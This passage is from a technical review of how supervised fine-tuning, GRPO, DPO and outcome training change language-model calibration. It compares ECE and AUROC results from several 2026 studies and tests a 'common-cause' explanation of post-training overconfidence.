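Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, come closest to this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways, for 1,600 steps each, on the same 35,000 examples: with cross-entropy on the right answers, with GRPO and a 0-or-1 reward, and with DPO. Four of the seven test tasks ask for a label, such as yes or no, or the topic of a news article. For these, confidence is the probability of the chosen label, rescaled over the allowed labels. The other three are grade-school math and trivia with and without retrieved documents. For these, Xie and colleagues used self-evaluation, with "Yes" and "No" as the possible verdicts. The averages over the seven tasks were:

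| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The abstract states that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". The table doesn't support this for ECE, which fell on all seven tasks under both methods. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. DPO lowered it by 0.021 on average, but nearly all of that drop comes from grade-school math, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

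The main difficulty is the starting model, which Qwen's developers had already finished training with GRPO, according to Xie and colleagues. On the four labeling tasks, its average confidence was about 0.985 and its accuracy 82%, so it had little room to become more confident. The experiment shows that supervised training can correct a model's overconfidence and that more GRPO or DPO mostly doesn't, but it can't show how the overconfidence arose.

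The comparison is still good evidence for the common-cause view. All three copies learned from the same correct labels, so labelers' preference for confident wording can't explain why supervised training reached an ECE of 0.034 while the other two copies stayed above 0.11. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, and supervised training applied it directly to the tokens that Xie and colleagues used to measure confidence.

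The study provides much less evidence about preferences. Each DPO pair contrasted a right label with a randomly chosen wrong one or, for math and trivia, a right answer with an empty string. No human judged their quality. Because both arms rewarded correctness, the study compares training methods rather than sources of reward.

Xie and colleagues also tested other finished chat models without training them further. Their average ECE ranged from 0.111 for GLM-4 9B to 0.256 for Gemma 3 4B. On three of the labeling tasks, GLM-4's ECE was between 0.016 and 0.037, so a finished chat model can be well calibrated, at least on simple classification.

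### The switch at one half

The detailed results allow a sharper test of reward maximization. The GRPO run gave the model a reward of 1 for each correct verdict on its own answers and 0 for each wrong one. Maximizing this reward should push the model's confidence toward 100% when an answer is more likely right than wrong, and toward 0% when it is more likely wrong. Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Below are five of these groups, each with its accuracy followed by its average confidence.

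| Group, from least confident | Starting model | Supervised | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 21% / 0.00 | 8% / 0.17 | 14% / 0.00 | 16% / 0.00 |
| 4th | 34% / 0.98 | 23% / 0.31 | 30% / 0.00 | 27% / 0.00 |
| 5th | 45% / 1.00 | 44% / 0.46 | 44% / 0.01 | 42% / 0.29 |
| 6th | 59% / 1.00 | 64% / 0.64 | 67% / 0.96 | 62% / 1.00 |
| 8th | 82% / 1.00 | 91% / 0.86 | 89% / 1.00 | 87% / 1.00 |

After supervised training, confidence follows accuracy fairly closely. After GRPO and DPO, confidence jumps from near 0 to near 1 as accuracy passes 50%. In the starting model, the jump occurs at an accuracy of around 30%.

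Xie and colleagues remark on the new position of the jump without deriving it, but it follows from the two objectives. If the model can't tell a group of answers apart and a share p of them is right, rewarding correct verdicts shifts the log-odds of "Yes" by (2p − 1)/β at the penalized optimum. DPO on pairs of right and wrong verdicts shifts them by log(p/(1 − p))/β. Both shifts are zero at p = 0.5 and change sign there. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.001 for GRPO and 0.05 for DPO, so at p = 0.7 the shifts are 400 and 17. Either is enough to produce near-certainty from almost any starting point. The two algorithms thus made the same characteristic error, as the common-cause view predicts.

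The calibration error includes both underconfidence and overconfidence. On TriviaQA, GRPO lowered the model's average confidence from about 72% to 50%, slightly below its accuracy of 54%. After DPO, average confidence and accuracy were both about 53%. ECE was still 0.191 after GRPO and 0.172 after DPO, because confidence was too low on the weaker half of the answers and too high on the stronger half.

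Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE to higher accuracy. These figures show that this is right for the labeling tasks, where GRPO raised average confidence slightly, to 0.994, and accuracy by more. But accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed, and ECE fell there because the jump moved to a better place.

All-or-nothing confidence like this is hard to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31%. With the supervised model, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%, so a developer can use the threshold to control how often the system looks up documents.

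### Before and after the reasoning

The ranking of training methods can reverse depending on where in a response researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems. One learned by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, and another by GRPO with a reward for correctness. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes the attempts and the larger model supplies a target distribution for every token.

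Their confidence score measures how sharply peaked the next-token distribution is. They first computed it before the model had written anything, and checked whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. They then averaged it over each finished attempt and held a second vote using only the most confident tenth of attempts. The results below are averages over four math tests.

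| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident tenth votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the GRPO model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. After reasoning, its confidence was more useful than any other model's, and it was the only trained model for which filtering by confidence improved the vote. The first result is firmer because AUROC was 0.255 on the largest of the four tests, whereas more than half of the improvement in voting came from one 30-problem competition.

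Supervised training did well in the experiment by Xie and colleagues but poorly here, both before and after reasoning, probably because the cross-entropy loss applied to different tokens. In the first study, the loss trained the labels and verdicts from which confidence was read, while in the second it trained the wording of solutions. The loss on that wording does not tie the first token of a solution to the difficulty of the problem.

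This study had no preference-trained copy, so it can't compare the two kinds of reward. Its results do mean that a fair comparison has to measure the same type of confidence at the same point in the response.

### Following one model through its stages

The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu 3 on Llama 3.1 8B by supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then outcome training, and published a checkpoint after each stage. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all four checkpoints, including the base model, on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, and counted the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. They also measured the entropy of the first token, which the last column gives as the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

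| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Error rate among confident answers | First-token choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 38 |
| Supervised | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8.0% | 17 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 11.6% | 9 |
| Outcome training | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13.5% | 7 |

The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, is the relevant one for calibration. A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than 5% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.95 or above. The base model meets that standard, and each later stage moves further from it.

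The common-cause view predicts the second and third steps but not the first, in which supervised fine-tuning added nearly four points to the error rate without any reward. DPO then added about three and a half points, and outcome training just under two. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that cross-entropy on a single correct answer penalizes any spread of probability. But pre-training also uses cross-entropy on a single next token, and it produced the calibrated base model. A better explanation may be that whoever wrote the fine-tuning answers knew things the model doesn't, so the model learned to answer confidently where it should be unsure.

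The prompt format may also contribute to overconfidence. In a separate test, Huang, Li and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which they tested both in chat format and with the base model's plain prompt. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave 18 confident wrong answers. The instruction-tuned version gave 637 in chat format and 108 with the plain prompt, so removing the chat format eliminated about 85% of the increase. It eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral 7B and two thirds for Qwen3-8B. Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts support this only for Mistral, where the weights account for slightly more than half of the increase.

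The small last step does not prove that outcome training is milder than DPO, because the model was already concentrated by then and the two stages differed in length, data and strength. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The number of confident errors for the same base Llama 3.1 8B is 23, 38 or 63 in different tables, and two tables disagree on whether instruction tuning raised or lowered accuracy. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the rise from 63 to 852, but the step from 621 to 852 during outcome training deserves more caution.

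Huang, Li and colleagues also followed a Mistral 7B family from base model to supervised model to DPO. The typical answer grew from 3 tokens to about 10 and then to 30 or 40, so an average over tokens mostly reflects how predictable the phrasing is. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem in a closely related family by measuring agreement among sampled answers. By this measure, the base and supervised models were both better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This result fits the common-cause view better than the Tulu results do, because calibration worsens at the step where the training objective stops being a proper scoring rule. It also suggests that some of the calibration change measured at Tulu 3's supervised step reflects wording more than answers. The comparison included no outcome-trained checkpoint.

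A third experiment varied the amount of preference training. Huang, Li and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model with DPO for ten passes over the data. Between the first pass and the tenth, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The drop in accuracy can account for only about 0.05 of the 0.13 rise in ECE, so confidence must have increased as well.

They trace this to the DPO loss. If a pair appears in the data with only one verdict, as most do, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the preferred and rejected answers becomes, whatever the value of β. Training for long enough will therefore overshoot the target distribution. This resembles the overconfident image classifiers more than reward maximization, since the DPO loss is itself a cross-entropy on the labelers' choices.

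With their remedy, a cap on the gap, accuracy stayed at 47.6% and ECE rose only to 0.363 after ten passes. Accuracy plus ECE, which equals average confidence when a model is overconfident at every confidence level, was 0.839 with or without the cap. The cap probably did more to preserve the model's knowledge than to limit its average confidence.

### Does one temperature serve every task?

Temperature scaling is a second way to compare the two kinds of training. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration with a single temperature. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

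Under ideal assumptions, a single temperature can exactly reverse the effect of a preference reward but not that of a correctness reward. A temperature fitted on some tasks should therefore transfer to other tasks better after preference training than after outcome training.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues provide the best recent data on the first half of this prediction. They fitted one temperature per model on their mixture of questions, then applied it to new questions from that mixture and to ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions. The table gives ECE before and after this adjustment.

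| Model | Same mixture | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

Temperature scaling helped in all eight cases, but it never came close to fully correcting calibration on the mixture it was fitted to. On ARC-Challenge, it reduced calibration error by between 12% (OLMo 2) and 74% (Vicuna). A single temperature is evidently not enough for every task, even after DPO. Vicuna, for which the correction transferred best, is also the only model whose documented training has no preference stage, so a successful correction isn't a sign that preference training caused the miscalibration.

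It is also uncertain how the Tulu model was trained. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), which uses the same four model families, describes its Tulu model as trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but its download link leads to the checkpoint that Huang, Li and colleagues list as the final, outcome-trained one. If Xiao, Hou and colleagues also used that checkpoint, then the model with the weakest repair on the mixture, which left an ECE of 0.113, had outcome training as well as DPO. That would be consistent with the prediction, but one model whose training is uncertain can't establish it.

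*EpiCaR* (2026), a study of repeated supervised training, fits a separate temperature for each model family and dataset, using 500 validation examples for each fit. This helps distinguish confidence that is only on the wrong scale from confidence that is wrong in other ways, but it can't show whether one temperature would work for all the datasets.

None of these studies fits a temperature after a known run of outcome training and then tests it on other tasks. The results of Xie and colleagues at least indicate how much rescaling could recover. Rescaling "Yes" and "No" can only help if more confident answers are still more likely to be correct. On TriviaQA after GRPO, the four most confident groups of answers all had an average confidence that rounds to 1.000, but their accuracies rose with confidence, from 79% to 89%, 93% and 96%. The tiny differences in confidence therefore still carried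 information that rescaling might use.

After DPO, the corresponding accuracies were 88%, 87%, 90% and 88%. When the model also had documents to read, they were 95%, 94%, 90% and 88%, so its most confident answers were less accurate than slightly less confident ones, which no change of temperature can correct. In this experiment, DPO did more harm to the order of the most confident answers, the opposite of what the idealized calculation suggests. Because both copies learned from correct labels, the cause must be the training method or its settings, not human preferences.

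### Where the two kinds of training differ

The table compares the main observations with the common-cause view. The first observation is a similarity between the two kinds of training, and the others are differences. The row on stated confidence draws on Leng and colleagues' reward-model experiments and Damani and colleagues' correctness training.

| Observation | Preference training or DPO | Outcome training | Common-cause view |
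|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation jumps from 0 to 1 near 50% accuracy | Yes | Yes | Predicts it |
| ECE after training on the same labels | 0.117 | 0.135 | Allows it |
| Added confident errors in Tulu 3, as a share of all questions | 1.6 points | 1.0 point | Allows it |
| AUROC after training on the same labels (0.806 at the start) | 0.785 | 0.809 | Counts against it |
| What the reward does to stated confidence | Favors high numbers if the reward model does | Ignores the number | Counts against it as a full explanation |

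The view is consistent with the differences in ECE and confident errors because it doesn't predict a fixed size for the effect, which depends on the strength of the penalty, the length of training and the order of the stages. The AUROC result is harder to explain. GRPO had a much weaker penalty, so reward maximization should have lowered AUROC more after GRPO than after DPO, but it fell more after DPO. This is a weak objection, though, because nearly all of the drop after DPO occurred on one task, where the training pairs contrasted correct answers with empty strings.

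*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes close to the experiment that would settle most of this. It studies how reinforcement learning carries over between checkable and open-ended tasks. It trains Qwen3-4B-Base on the same math prompts with the same PPO objective, once with a checker and once with a reward model that never sees the correct answer. Neither run has a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, so β doesn't have to be matched to the scale of the rewards. Both runs start from a base model that has had no reward training.

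Sampling many answers from both checkpoints, on math and other questions, would make their ECE and AUROC directly comparable. If maximization causes most of the calibration loss, both models should become far more confident than the base model, by similar amounts. If the content of the feedback matters more, the preference-trained model should be most confident in the wrong answers that its reward model scores highly.
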